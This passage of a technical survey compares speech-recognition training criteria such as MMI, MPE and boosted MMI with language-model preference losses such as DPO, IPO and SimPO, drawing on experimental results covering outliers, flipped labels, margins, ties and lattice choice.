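which is the amount by which hearing the recording reduces uncertainty about the words. The second term belongs to the language model, which acoustic training leaves fixed. What remains is the average log posterior of the correct transcript, and that is the MMI criterion. Macherey accordingly identifies MMI, for fixed priors, with Shannon's equivocation, the uncertainty about the message that remains after the signal arrives. Strictly, the information that recordings carry about words is a fact about speech, and training cannot change it. A better model captures more of it, so the criterion is a lower bound that training raises.

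*InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) interprets preference training in terms of the mutual information, given the prompt, between a response and a binary label marking it as chosen or rejected. It estimates this quantity with InfoNCE, a standard lower bound based on how well a scoring function picks the true item from a list. With a list of two and $\beta\,\Delta(y)$ as the scoring function, the InfoNCE loss is the DPO loss. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses the same interpretation.

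Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, make a broader claim about both reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and DPO. They treat the chosen responses as coming from one model and the rejected responses as coming from another, and interpret training as maximising the mutual information between the policy and the "chosen" model. Their Donsker–Varadhan bound also reduces to $\log\sigma$ of a difference of two scores when there is one response of each kind.

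The InfoPO reading agrees with the speech meaning in that the mutual information, here between responses and labels, is fixed by the dataset, and training only tightens the bound by fitting a better classifier. The formulas match because both criteria fit a classifier by its log posterior. But MMI concerns the link between input and output, while InfoPO holds the input fixed and concerns what a response reveals about its label. A binary label carries at most one bit, whereas a ten-word sentence carries about 66 bits if each word is as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely ones. A model could therefore extract the full bit from every preference pair and still have little information about which of all possible responses suits the prompt.

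The bound can also fail on real preference data. InfoNCE requires the competitor to come from the general pool of responses, so Xiao and colleagues assume that the rejected response is an ordinary sample from the reference model. But in a real preference dataset the rejected response is the loser of a comparison, which makes the two responses easier to tell apart than the theory assumes. The mutual information estimated from the loss can therefore be too high.

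Lv and colleagues argue more loosely. Two separate models of the responses do not determine the joint distribution that mutual information requires. Their scoring function has the "chosen" model in its denominator where the DPO loss has the reference model, so getting from one to the other takes more than a substitution. They also conclude that RLHF cannot give a model abilities that its base model lacks, because reweighting cannot raise a response from zero probability. But an ordinary language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so under their definition it already has the capacity to answer every question, and the conclusion rules out very little.

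Both papers use the theory to propose new losses, built on other estimators of mutual information, to keep the probability of chosen responses from falling. Lv and colleagues' loss scored 40.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 36.5% for DPO. But KTO, an existing loss with a different motivation, scored 41.8% in the same comparison. The first term of the InfoPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, so InfoPO's gains may come as much from likelihood training as from information theory.

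### Equal formulas and unequal results

DPO and two-item MMI have the same loss on the training outputs, and this loss determines the direction in which the scores of those outputs should move. But a training step changes the model's parameters, which also affects sentences and prompts outside the training set. These effects depend on the model, the data and the starting point, none of which appears in the formula.

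Veselý and colleagues trained the same neural network on 300 hours of telephone speech with four of the criteria. On the test set, cross-entropy training alone gave a WER of 19.8%. Adding MMI reduced it to 18.4%, boosted MMI to 18.3%, MPE to 18.2% and sMBR to 18.0%. Each criterion lowered WER by at least 1.4 points, but the MMI and MPE results were only 0.2 points apart, even though their gradients look very different in the example of the four words.

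The same formula can also produce very different outcomes. In Povey and Woodland's experiments with 68 hours of speech, eight rounds of plain MPE raised the criterion from 0.66 to 0.80 and cut the error rate on the training lattices from 41.8% to 28.5%, but the error rate on new speech rose from 46.6% to 50.7%. When they mixed in some likelihood statistics, the criterion reached almost the same value, 0.79, and the error rate on new speech fell from 46.6% to 43.1%. The criterion's value therefore did not distinguish a model that was worse than its starting point from one that was much better.

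Novosad (2026) trained a modern end-to-end recogniser with MWER, whose update has the same structure as GRPO's. The recogniser already transcribed its training data so well that picking the best candidate from every list would have lowered the error rate on that data by only 0.007 points. The rewards within a list therefore differed by little more than noise, and all four training runs raised WER by 6.2 to 8.9 points.

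## Theory: outliers, wrong labels and margins

A large training set is likely to contain some wrong transcripts. Suppose a speaker says "bat", the transcriber types "bad", and the model assigns "bad" a posterior of 0.01. MMI then weights the update towards "bad" by 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, about ten times the weight of 0.1 for a correctly transcribed utterance with a posterior of 0.9.

### Outliers in speech training

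Under MCE with slope 1, which multiplies these weights by the posterior, the typing error gets 0.0099 and the good utterance 0.09, about nine times as much. MPE behaves similarly. With two hypotheses on the list, its gradient is $P(y^*)\,(1-P(y^*))$ times the difference in their accuracy. For a given difference, the gradient is largest when the two are equally probable and approaches zero as either becomes certain. The weights differ because $-\log P(y^*)$ grows without limit as the posterior approaches zero, whereas an utterance can add at most one sentence error to the MCE loss, and no more than the errors in its worst hypothesis to the MPE loss.

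In the slides for their 2002 paper, Povey and Woodland list this sensitivity as a problem of MMI, with mistranscribed and confusing utterances as examples, and describe MPE as less affected. They also object to MCE because the weight of a frame depends on how the recording is cut into utterances. For example, if ten short utterances each have a posterior of 0.8, MCE gives each correct transcript a weight of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the ten are joined into one long utterance, their joint posterior is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11, and the weight on each part falls to about 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.02. Under MMI the weights stay the same, because the logarithm of a product is a sum.

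According to Woodland and Povey, a 1995 thesis by Valtchev tried reducing the weight that MMI gives to utterances far from the decision boundary, as MCE does, but recognition did not improve. Their own results suggest a reason. Half of their test data came from the CallHome corpus of telephone calls, which made up only a small part of the training set. Tripling the weight of the CallHome training data improved the likelihood-trained model by 0.7 points on the smaller test set. After two rounds of MMI, the same change made almost no difference (41.8% without it, 41.9% with it). Woodland and Povey suggest that MMI had already put extra weight on the poorly recognised speech. An utterance with a low posterior may have a wrong transcript, but it may also be a kind of speech that the model has yet to learn, in which case down-weighting it discards useful information. Whether down-weighting helps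 presumably depends on how many of the outliers are errors.

The problem came up again in 2016, when Povey, Peddinti and colleagues reported in *Purely sequence-trained neural networks for ASR based on lattice-free MMI* that, in initial results, lattice-free MMI was more sensitive to transcription errors. On 300 hours of telephone speech it reached a WER of 15.5%, against 16.9% for cross-entropy followed by sMBR. On the TED-LIUM corpus of recorded talks it reached 11.2% against 11.3%, even with a clean-up stage that removed mistranscribed passages. On recordings of meetings, the gain grew when they dropped utterances whose transcripts didn't resemble any of the recogniser's hypotheses. This sensitivity fits the theory, since sMBR is bounded and MMI isn't. But lattice-free MMI also started from an untrained network and used a lower frame rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of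 the loss's shape.

### Margins and boosted MMI

A margin is the amount by which training requires the correct answer to outscore its competitors. A recogniser that scores the correct word "bat" only slightly above "bad" on the training data may rank them the other way for a new speaker, so training with a margin-based criterion continues to widen the gap until it reaches a set size. For sentences, it makes sense to require a larger margin over a hypothesis with many errors than over one with a single wrong phone.

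Boosted MMI, from Povey, Kanevsky and colleagues (2008), in *Boosted MMI for model and feature-space discriminative training*, does this by changing only the denominator:

$$F_{\text{bMMI}} = \sum_r \log \frac{p(x_r \mid y^*_r)^{\kappa}\,P_{\text{LM}}(y^*_r)}{\sum_{y \in L_r} p(x_r \mid y)^{\kappa}\,P_{\text{LM}}(y)\,e^{-b\,A(y,\,y^*_r)}}.$$

Here $A$ is the phone accuracy from MPE and $b \ge 0$ is the boosting factor. A hypothesis with few correct phones loses little of its score, so it becomes a stronger competitor than it was under the model's original scores. In the earlier four-word example, $b = 0.5$ changes the posteriors as follows.

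| Word | Correct phones | Posterior | Boosted posterior | MMI gradient | Boosted MMI gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bat (correct) | 3 | 0.40 | 0.24 | +0.60 | +0.76 |
| bad | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| cat | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| pick | 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.10 | −0.27 |

The push against "pick" nearly triples, while the push against "bad" and "cat" hardly changes. The weight on the transcript labelled correct also rises, even if the label is wrong. A margin therefore guards against leads that are too small but does not protect against wrong labels.

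Setting $b$ normally takes trial and error. Saon and Povey, in *Penalty Function Maximization for Large Margin HMM Training*, instead looked for the largest margin that the training data would support. They required the correct word sequence to outscore every competitor by $\rho$ times the number of frames in which the competitor had the wrong state, and maximised $\rho$ minus a penalty for violations. Replacing the hardest competitor in the penalty with a smooth sum over all competitors turns the penalty into a boosted MMI term. On 50 hours of English broadcast news, their criterion peaked in roughly the same range of $\rho$ as accuracy. The WER at $\rho = 0.2$ was 21.2%, compared with 22.2% for MMI and 21.9% for MPE. The best $\rho$ was also 0.2 on 1,400 hours of Arabic.

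### The link to support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that maximises the margin between classes. Heigold, Deselaers and colleagues (2008), in *Modified MMI/MPE*, proved that the speech criteria turn into SVMs in a limit. Write $m(y) = s(y^*) - s(y)$ for the lead of the correct answer over competitor $y$, and demand a lead of 1. The standard SVM loss, called the hinge loss, is the shortfall against the worst competitor:

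$$\ell_{\text{hinge}} = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{y \ne y^*}\,\big(1 - m(y)\big)\Big).$$

The full SVM objective adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Modified MMI keeps the penalty and replaces the hinge loss with

$$\ell_\gamma = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\Big(1 + \sum_{y \ne y^*} e^{\gamma(1 - m(y))}\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ controls the smoothness. As $\gamma$ grows, the largest exponential swamps the others, and the logarithm returns its exponent divided by $\gamma$, or zero if every competitor is beaten by more than 1. Suppose the correct answer leads two competitors by 0.2 and 3. The hinge loss is 0.8, while $\ell_\gamma$ is 1.21 for $\gamma = 1$ and 0.80003 for $\gamma = 10$. Apart from a constant, modified MMI is boosted MMI with a parameter penalty.

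In modified MPE, the posteriors include the same margin. As $\gamma$ grows, all the probability moves to the correct hypothesis if it leads by more than 1, and otherwise to its closest competitor. The criterion then becomes an SVM whose loss is the number of phone errors in that hypothesis. Heigold and colleagues prefer this bounded loss because a single observation cannot dominate it and because theoretical guarantees for the hinge loss don't carry over to the recognition error. The proof of this limit covers the value of the criterion at each parameter setting of a log-linear model. It does not guarantee that training finds the best setting, because the HMM alignment makes the problem non-convex.

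The same theory also explains three practices of speech engineers. Heigold and colleagues interpret probability scaling as the choice of $\gamma$, and I-smoothing as a parameter penalty centred on the likelihood-trained model. They interpret training with a weak language model as an approximate margin, because it weakens the prior that favours likely sentences.

### When do margins matter?

Heigold and colleagues predicted that margins would matter most with sparse data and few training errors. If the model already gets everything right in training, it can only improve by widening the gap between the scores of correct transcriptions and their competitors. With plentiful data and many remaining errors, reducing the errors matters more.

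They tested this on two tasks. Sietill consists of German digit strings, with an 11-word vocabulary and 5.5 hours of training speech. The other uses European Parliament speeches, with 92 hours of training speech, 50,000 dictionary entries and a strong baseline from a 2007 evaluation. On the digits, the smaller model had a WER of 1.98% with likelihood training, 1.88% with MMI and 1.72% with MMI and a margin, so adding the margin helped more than switching to MMI. On the Parliament speeches, MPE lowered the WER from 12.0% to 11.5% on the 2007 test set, and adding a margin lowered it to 11.3%. On the 2006 evaluation set, the margin raised the WER from 10.1% to 10.2%.

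These results fit the prediction, but the digits experiment used MMI and the Parliament experiment used MPE. *Margin-Space Integration of MPE Loss via Differencing of MMI Functionals* (McDermott, Watanabe and Nakamura, 2009) found that margins help MMI more than MPE on the same data. On 101 hours of MIT lectures, the best margin improved MMI by 1.7 points and MPE by 0.2. So the small gain in the Parliament experiment may be due as much to the criterion as to the amount of data.

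McDermott and colleagues also showed how the two criteria are related. Let $E(y)$ be the number of errors in hypothesis $y$, and write the loss of margin-based MMI as $-s(y^*) + \log\sum_y e^{s(y) + bE(y)}$. Its derivative with respect to $b$ is

$$\frac{\sum_y E(y)\,e^{s(y) + bE(y)}}{\sum_y e^{s(y) + bE(y)}},$$

which is the expected number of errors, or the MPE loss with margin $b$. MMI therefore adds up the MPE loss over all margins below $b$. Criteria that add it up over a limited range lie between the two, but showed no clear advantage in their experiments.

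Zhang, Manohar and colleagues (2021) also tested margins with neural networks in *On Lattice-Free Boosted MMI Training*, training recognisers on 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks. In the table, the HMM system predicts characters in context, and the CTC system predicts word pieces and can output a blank between them. For the MIT and Japanese lectures and for LibriSpeech, the table shows the best of several margins tried on the same evaluation data, which slightly overstates the margin's benefit.

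| Task | Training speech | Criterion | WER without margin | WER with margin | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German digits, smaller model | 5.5 hours | MMI | 1.88% | 1.72% | 8.5% |
| German digits, larger model | 5.5 hours | MMI | 1.77% | 1.59% | 10.2% |
| European Parliament, 2007 test | 92 hours | MPE | 11.5% | 11.3% | 1.7% |
| MIT lectures | 101 hours | MMI | 32.8% | 31.1% | 5.2% |
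| MIT lectures | 101 hours | MPE | 31.1% | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| Japanese lectures | 230 hours | MMI | 18.7% | 18.1% | 3.2% |
| Japanese lectures | 230 hours | MPE | 18.3% | 18.3% | 0% |
| LibriSpeech, harder set, HMM system | 960 hours | Lattice-free MMI | 9.5% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| LibriSpeech, harder set, CTC system | 960 hours | Lattice-free MMI | 10.6% | 10.3% | 2.8% |

The amount of data alone doesn't predict how much a margin helps, since the HMM system on LibriSpeech gained more than any of the lecture systems. This is still consistent with Heigold and colleagues' account, because they also expected margins to help when there are few training errors, and large networks can fit their training data closely. Zhang and colleagues suspect a more practical cause. Only the HMM system had time constraints on its correct labels, which would make the boost's frame-by-frame error estimates more accurate.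 Doubling the boost from 0.5 to 1.0 made the CTC system worse than it was with no margin, raising its WER to 10.9%.

### DPO with flipped labels

In preference training, the equivalent of a wrong transcript is a pair with flipped labels. Let $h = \beta\,\Delta(y_c) - \beta\,\Delta(y_r)$ be the gap in the DPO loss, so that a pair has weight $\sigma(-h)$. All pairs start with weight 0.5, so a flipped pair has no special influence at first.

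That changes as the model learns from the correct pairs. Suppose most annotators prefer concise answers, and training has brought the typical correct pair to $h = 2$. A similar pair with flipped labels is then at $h = -2$ and has a weight of 0.88, about seven times the 0.12 of a correct pair. DPO thus develops MMI's outlier problem during training. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of otherwise similar pairs is flipped, the updates from correct and flipped pairs cancel at $h = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$, which is 2.2 for 10%. But a model large enough to memorise individual pairs can fit the wrong labels as well as the right ones, and then nothing in the loss stops the gaps from growing.

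Label-smoothed DPO assumes a flip rate $\epsilon$ and mixes in the loss for the reversed pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(h) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-h).$$

With label smoothing, the weight becomes $\sigma(-h) - \epsilon$. In speech terms, the numerator of the chosen response drops from 1 to $1-\epsilon$, and the rejected response gets a numerator of $\epsilon$. Speech recognition training also uses fractional numerators when the alignment of a transcript is uncertain, but it gives none of the numerator to a wrong sentence. Smoothing caps the gap $h$ at 2.2 for $\epsilon = 0.1$, but the pairs that contradict the model still have by far the largest weights.

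Robust DPO subtracts the reversed loss instead and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(h) + \epsilon\log\sigma(-h)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

Robust DPO's gradient weight is $\sigma(-h) + \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}$. If labels flip at random at the rate $\epsilon$, the second term offsets the bias from flipped labels on average, and the expected gradient equals that of DPO on clean labels. This weight has no close match among the speech criteria, and it implies a numerator above one for the chosen response. The guarantee covers only the average over many pairs, so it doesn't prevent a model from memorising a particular flipped pair.

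Identity preference optimization (IPO) caps the gap in another way. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, place it in a general framework by Azar and colleagues, in which DPO and IPO differ in the function they apply to the preference probability. The resulting IPO loss is a squared error,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

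so training aims for a fixed gap, $h = 0.5$, and pulls back any pair that exceeds it. Flipped labels at a rate of 10% shrink the best common gap by 20%. The closest speech idea is the penalty that lattice-free MMI puts on the squared outputs of its network, which also keeps scores from growing indefinitely. But a squared error is the opposite of a bounded loss, and the weight of a contradictory pair keeps rising the further the model disagrees with it.

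The table gives the weight of a pair at three gaps, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The IPO weights are scaled to match DPO at the start. A negative weight means training narrows the gap.

| Loss | $h = -2$ | $h = 0$ | $h = 2$ | Gap at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | none |
| Label-smoothed DPO | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.2 |
| Robust DPO | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.24 | none |
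| IPO | 2.50 | 0.50 | −1.50 | 0.5 |
| DPO with a fixed offset of 1.1 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 | none |
| MCE (slope 1) with DPO's scores | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | none |

Only the MCE loss reduces the weight of a pair when the model strongly contradicts its label. The noise-robust variants of DPO keep MMI's outlier weighting and either change how far training goes or correct its average direction. Valtchev's negative result is a reason not to assume that MCE's weighting would work better, but it comes from transcripts, where a contradiction is more likely to mean a hard example than a wrong label.

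### Margins and ties in preference pairs

Offset DPO replaces $\log\sigma(h)$ with $\log\sigma(h - \delta)$, where the offset $\delta$ is larger for stronger preferences. This is boosted MMI over a list of two. Boosting the rejected response by $e^{\delta}$ in the denominator gives

$$\log\frac{e^{s(y_c)}}{e^{s(y_c)} + e^{s(y_r) + \delta}} = \log\sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r) - \delta\big),$$

with the strength of the preference in place of the number of phone errors. SimPO uses the same margin for every pair, like the basic SVM. It also drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$. As Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, point out, only $\beta$ and the margin then regulate how far the model drifts from its starting point.

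A fixed margin is questionable when the two responses are about equally good. Developers usually discard such pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping them. They sampled 32 translations of each Chinese sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and ranked them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, in which the slightly better one still counted as chosen. Adding the tied pairs to DPO's training data lowered translation quality at nearly every distance from the reference model. It also kept the model closer to the reference model. This is expected in theory, because the ideal gap is the log-odds that a judge prefers the chosen response, which is zero for a tie.

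The remedy was to model ties explicitly. In one version, a response wins with probability $\sigma(h - \alpha)$, where $h$ is its gap over the other response, and the probability left after both responses' chances of winning is the probability of a tie. For clear pairs, this is the same as offset DPO with a fixed offset. With $\alpha = \log 3 \approx 1.1$, two equally good responses tie half the time. For pairs labelled as ties, training pushes the gap towards zero. This version used all the pairs without the loss of quality, and it also learned to distinguish ties from wins. The table shows the average gap and its standard deviation on new pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$.

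| Training | Gap on clear pairs | Gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Explicit tie model, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

After ordinary DPO on pairs with a clear winner, the average gap on ties is near zero, but the individual gaps are very large in both directions. The model strongly favors one translation over another even when both have the same metric score. Discarding ties therefore protects average quality but leaves the model overconfident about pairs of similar quality.

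*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "noisy" in a different sense, to describe pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model. It argues that a DPO-style loss on such pairs can lower the probability of good responses. Its method, ComPO, applies ordinary preference training to the other pairs. For the noisy pairs, it makes small random changes to the model, checks whether each change raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and combines these yes-or-no results into an update. ComPO improved on existing methods across models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. However, similar likelihoods don't imply a doubtful label. In speech recognition, MCE and MPE concentrate on competitors that score nearly the same as the correct transcript, because the transcriber's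 label settles which one is right.

Najafi and Fyshe tackle outliers directly. Their method, MMPO, rescales the reference model's log-probabilities within each batch so that extreme values cannot dominate the gradient. If $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the resulting scores of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss in their published code is

$$-\log\big(e^{s_c} + e^{s_r}\big) - \log\sigma(s_c - s_r) = -s_c.$$

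The rejected response cancels out, and the rescaled part of $s_c$ doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so only likelihood training on the chosen response remains. This would explain why MMPO was less sensitive to $\beta$ than DPO and SimPO in the MMPO experiments, as $\beta$ has no effect on its gradient. It also means that MMPO's results, including win rates that matched or exceeded those of DPO and SimPO, are evidence for likelihood training on good responses and not for a way of handling outlier pairs.

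## Speech experiments: which competitors to train against

The MMI denominator sums over every word sequence the recogniser could output. The 27,000-word vocabulary in Woodland and Povey's tests allows about $2 \times 10^{44}$ ten-word sequences. With large vocabularies, recognising the whole training set again in every round took too much computation. Any substitute that takes less computation leaves some wrong sentences out of the sum, and training does not push those down.

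### From N-best lists to lattices

Early systems used an N-best list, the N most probable sentences for an utterance according to the likelihood-trained model. For a long utterance, such a list can omit most of the plausible sentences. If a sentence has ten places where two words are about equally probable, the choices combine into 1,024 sentences, and a list of 100 leaves out nine-tenths of them. A lattice represents all 1,024 with 20 arcs, one for each candidate word.

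Valtchev, Odell and colleagues (1996) used lattices to make MMI practical for large vocabularies, and trained on up to 66 hours of speech from the Wall Street Journal corpus. Each lattice node marks the end of a word at a particular time, and each arc stands for one pronunciation of a word. Every round of training reuses the same stored lattices. A forward-backward pass sums the probabilities of all the paths without listing them, which gives the posterior of each arc.

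Preparing lattices took a lot of processor time. On a 550 MHz Pentium III, Woodland and Povey needed about five times the length of the audio to generate word lattices, and another two times its length to mark the phones and their times. For their 265 hours of speech, that comes to about 1,850 hours of processor time before training starts. Their paper *Improved Discriminative Training Techniques for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition* reports that each round of MMI then took about 0.4 times the length of the audio, nearly six times as long as a round of likelihood training.

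The WER of the lattice path closest to the correct transcript shows how much the lattice covers. On the 18-hour training set, the recogniser's best guess had a WER of 24.6%, while the closest path had 6.2%. So the lattices contained most of the right words, but in many utterances no path matched the correct transcript exactly. *Improved Discriminative Training Using Phone Lattices* uses lattices of phones instead, and reports relative WER reductions of about 8% to 12% on telephone speech and broadcast news.

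### Weak language models and acoustic scaling

A lattice with thousands of paths may still provide few effective competitors. If one path has nearly all the posterior probability, training has little effect on the others. Speech researchers found two ways to spread the probability over more paths.

One is to use a weaker language model in training than in recognition. Suppose the speaker says "the bat flew away". A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, gives "the bad flew away" such a low probability that "bad" gets almost no posterior, however similar it sounds. The acoustic model then learns almost nothing about /t/ and /d/ from this utterance. A unigram model scores each word only by its frequency, so "bad" stays in competition and the acoustic model has to separate the two words by their sound.

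The other is the acoustic scale $\kappa$, which flattens the posterior by scaling down the acoustic model's log-likelihoods. Multiplying the language model's log-probability by $1/\kappa$ instead gives the same best path but leaves the posterior sharp. Woodland and Povey counted the HMM states with a denominator posterior above 0.01 at each point in time. The average was 1.6 when they scaled up the language model and 8.2 when they scaled down the acoustic model.

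With the larger 18-hour model, MMI helped only with acoustic scaling, which gave the improvement reported earlier, from 50.6% to 49.9% WER. With language-model scaling, WER rose to 51.0% after one round and 51.3% after two. Training with a unigram model instead of a bigram made less difference. With acoustic scaling, the smaller 18-hour model reached 49.8% with the bigram and 49.6% with the unigram. The unigram's advantage was larger without acoustic scaling, as one would expect if the two methods have the same effect.

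Povey and Woodland repeated the test on read business news, using their largest model and two test sets. Likelihood training gave WERs of 9.30% and 9.96%. MMI with both devices lowered these to 8.80% and 9.40%, and MMI with neither lowered them to 9.23% and 9.61%. On telephone conversations, the most complex models did not improve without the two devices.

Frame discrimination takes the same idea to its limit by dropping words and phone order from the denominator. Every HMM state then competes at every frame, weighted by its frequency in the training data, so the competitors include impossible sequences. After four rounds on the 68-hour telephone task, frame discrimination had a WER of 44.8%, which was better than likelihood training (46.0%) but worse than MMI (43.9%). Woodland and Povey suggest that it may train the model on confusions that never arise in practice.

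Results with neural networks are less favourable to the unigram model. *Sequence Discriminative Distributed Training of Long Short-Term Memory Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sak, Vinyals and colleagues, 2014) reports training on about 1,900 hours of Google voice search and dictation. *Comparison of Lattice-Free and Lattice-Based Sequence Discriminative Training Criteria for LVCSR* (Michel, Schlüter and Ney, 2019) uses 300 hours of telephone speech and 250 hours of broadcasts and podcasts. The table shows WER before and after discriminative training with different language models. All of these runs used lattices.

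| Training speech and criterion | Before | Unigram | Bigram | Trigram or four-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, 18 hours, Gaussians, MMI | 51.5% | 49.6% | 49.8% | – |
| Google, 1,900 hours, sMBR | 10.7% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Telephone, 300 hours, MMI | 14.4% | 15.2% | – | 14.3% |
| Telephone, 300 hours, sMBR | 14.4% | 14.4% | – | 13.9% |
| Broadcasts, 250 hours, MMI | 14.2% | 13.8% | 13.4% | 13.9% |
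| Broadcasts, 250 hours, sMBR | 14.2% | 13.5% | 13.2% | 13.7% |

In three of the five comparisons with networks, training with a unigram model brought no gain or made recognition worse. Where researchers tried a bigram model with a network, it worked best. Michel (2026), in *Language Model Integration Into Acoustic Model Training*, offers a possible reason. A language model in training can steer the acoustic model away from spending capacity on words that sound alike but differ in meaning, which the recogniser's language model can separate anyway. With a unigram model, the network may still spend capacity on those words.

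DPO goes further than the unigram model by initially weighting plausible and implausible rejected responses equally. The speech results are a reason to check whether this is harmful, but they aren't conclusive, because a language model has no second model to rule out implausible answers.

### Which model generates the competitors

A lattice reflects the mistakes of the recogniser that produced it. Su, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Error Back Propagation For Sequence Training Of Context-Dependent Deep Networks*, tested how much this matters on about 300 hours of telephone speech. They trained their first network on frame labels from a Gaussian system, then refined it with further cross-entropy training on labels the network itself had produced. The textbook chapter *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training* gives the results for each combination of starting network and lattices.

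| Starting network | WER before | Source of the lattices | WER after sequence training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 16.2% | Gaussian system | 15.8% |
| First network | 16.2% | First network | 14.1% |
| Refined network | 15.6% | First network | 13.7% |
| Refined network | 15.6% | Refined network | 13.5% |

The first two rows start from the same network and differ only in the source of the lattices. The gain was 0.4 points with the older system's lattices and 2.1 points with the network's own. By comparison, the four criteria that Veselý and colleagues tested on a similar task ended up within 0.4 points of each other. The lattice source probably matters because a Gaussian system makes different mistakes from a network. Training with its lattices then lowers the probability of sentences that the network would rarely output, and the lattices omit some sentences that the network would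 output.

Competitors may not explain the whole difference, because a lattice also sets where words begin and end. Better timing of the correct labels helps by itself. The refinement step, which used no competitors, accounts for 0.6 of the 2.7 points between the first network and the best result. In a smaller experiment with 110 hours of speech, Veselý and colleagues found that cross-entropy training on fresh labels gave about half the improvement they had seen from MMI.

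Still, the result is directly relevant to preference training, where the rejected response often comes from another model. Such a pair is like a lattice generated by the Gaussian system, while on-policy data is like the lattices generated by the network itself.

### Lattices that go out of date

Lattices generated by a network match it only at the start of training, because each round changes what the network would output. Regenerating them takes a lot of computation, and early experiments showed little benefit. Woodland and Povey made new lattices after one round of MMI and found them no better for further training than the old ones. Veselý and colleagues got a small gain from new lattices after the first pass through the data and no further gain after the second.

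Wegmann (2010), in *Approximations to the MMI criterion and their effect on lattice-based MMI*, found a much larger effect by training for far longer. The model was deliberately small, with 1,500 states and one Gaussian per state, and was trained on 66 hours of read news. Its initial WER was about 18%. Over 100 rounds of MMI with the original lattices, the criterion rose steadily, while WER fell at first, levelled off and then got much worse. With likelihood training over the same number of rounds, WER settled at 17.7%.

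Wegmann traced this to the lattices, though most researchers would have called it overfitting. The lattices contain only the sentences that the starting model scored as plausible, and they fix the phone boundaries where that model placed them. Suppose the lattice for "bat" contains "bat" and "bad" but not "cat", and the model's scores for the three words are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. The true posterior of "bat" is 0.6, and its posterior within the lattice is 0.67. If training changes the ratio to 3 : 0.3 : 6.7, the posterior within the lattice rises to 0.91, so the criterion improves, but the true posterior falls to 0.3 and the recogniser now outputs "cat".

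In Wegmann's measurements, the gap between the lattice criterion and the true criterion was very small at first and grew as the parameters moved from their starting values. When the lattices were regenerated every round, the deterioration disappeared and there was no sign of overfitting. This is compatible with the two earlier results. Woodland and Povey got their best results after about two rounds, and a model whose parameters have changed so little probably still makes most of its original mistakes.

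Fresh lattices did not solve the problem in every experiment. Sak and colleagues decoded each utterance with the current parameters, so their competitors were at most slightly out of date. WER still began to rise after a few days of MMI training, while the MMI criterion kept improving even on held-out speech. The criterion therefore no longer tracked word errors in that experiment. sMBR was easier to train and reached a WER of 9.8% after two weeks.

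A fixed preference pair has the same weakness as an old lattice, but the problem is worse because the pair contains only one rejected response. The DPO loss can improve while probability moves to responses outside the pair, which include nearly all possible responses.

### Missing transcripts and runaway silence

A more serious problem arises when part of the correct transcript is missing from the lattice. If no path in the lattice contains the correct state at some frame, that state's numerator occupancy is 1, its denominator occupancy is 0, and the MMI gradient takes its full value of $\kappa$. If the lattice had contained the correct state with a posterior of 0.9, the gradient would have been only $0.1\kappa$. The gradient also does not shrink as the network improves, because the denominator occupancy stays at zero however highly the network scores the state.

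Silence is the most common case. The alignment of the correct transcript labels the brief pauses between words as silence, but the lattice often has no silence there. Training then keeps raising the score of silence until the network also starts to label speech as silence. According to *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training*, the number of silence frames in the output grows with each pass, and so does the number of deleted words.

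Veselý and colleagues dealt with this by frame rejection, which drops from the gradient every frame where the correct transcript and the lattice have no state in common. It removed 2.5% of the training data, and 78% of the rejected frames were in stretches shorter than half a second. On 110 hours of speech, ordinary MMI began to overfit after two passes. With frame rejection, training stayed stable for eight passes and reached a lower WER. Nearly all the improvement was on calls from the CallHome corpus, which matched the training data less well.

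Su and colleagues instead filled the gaps by adding an artificial silence arc alongside every word arc, joining the same two nodes. In a run with a fairly large learning rate, the system without these arcs overfitted severely within the first pass. With them, WER fell sharply in the first pass and then stayed fairly stable. F-smoothing, which mixes in the frame-level loss, could also control the overfitting.

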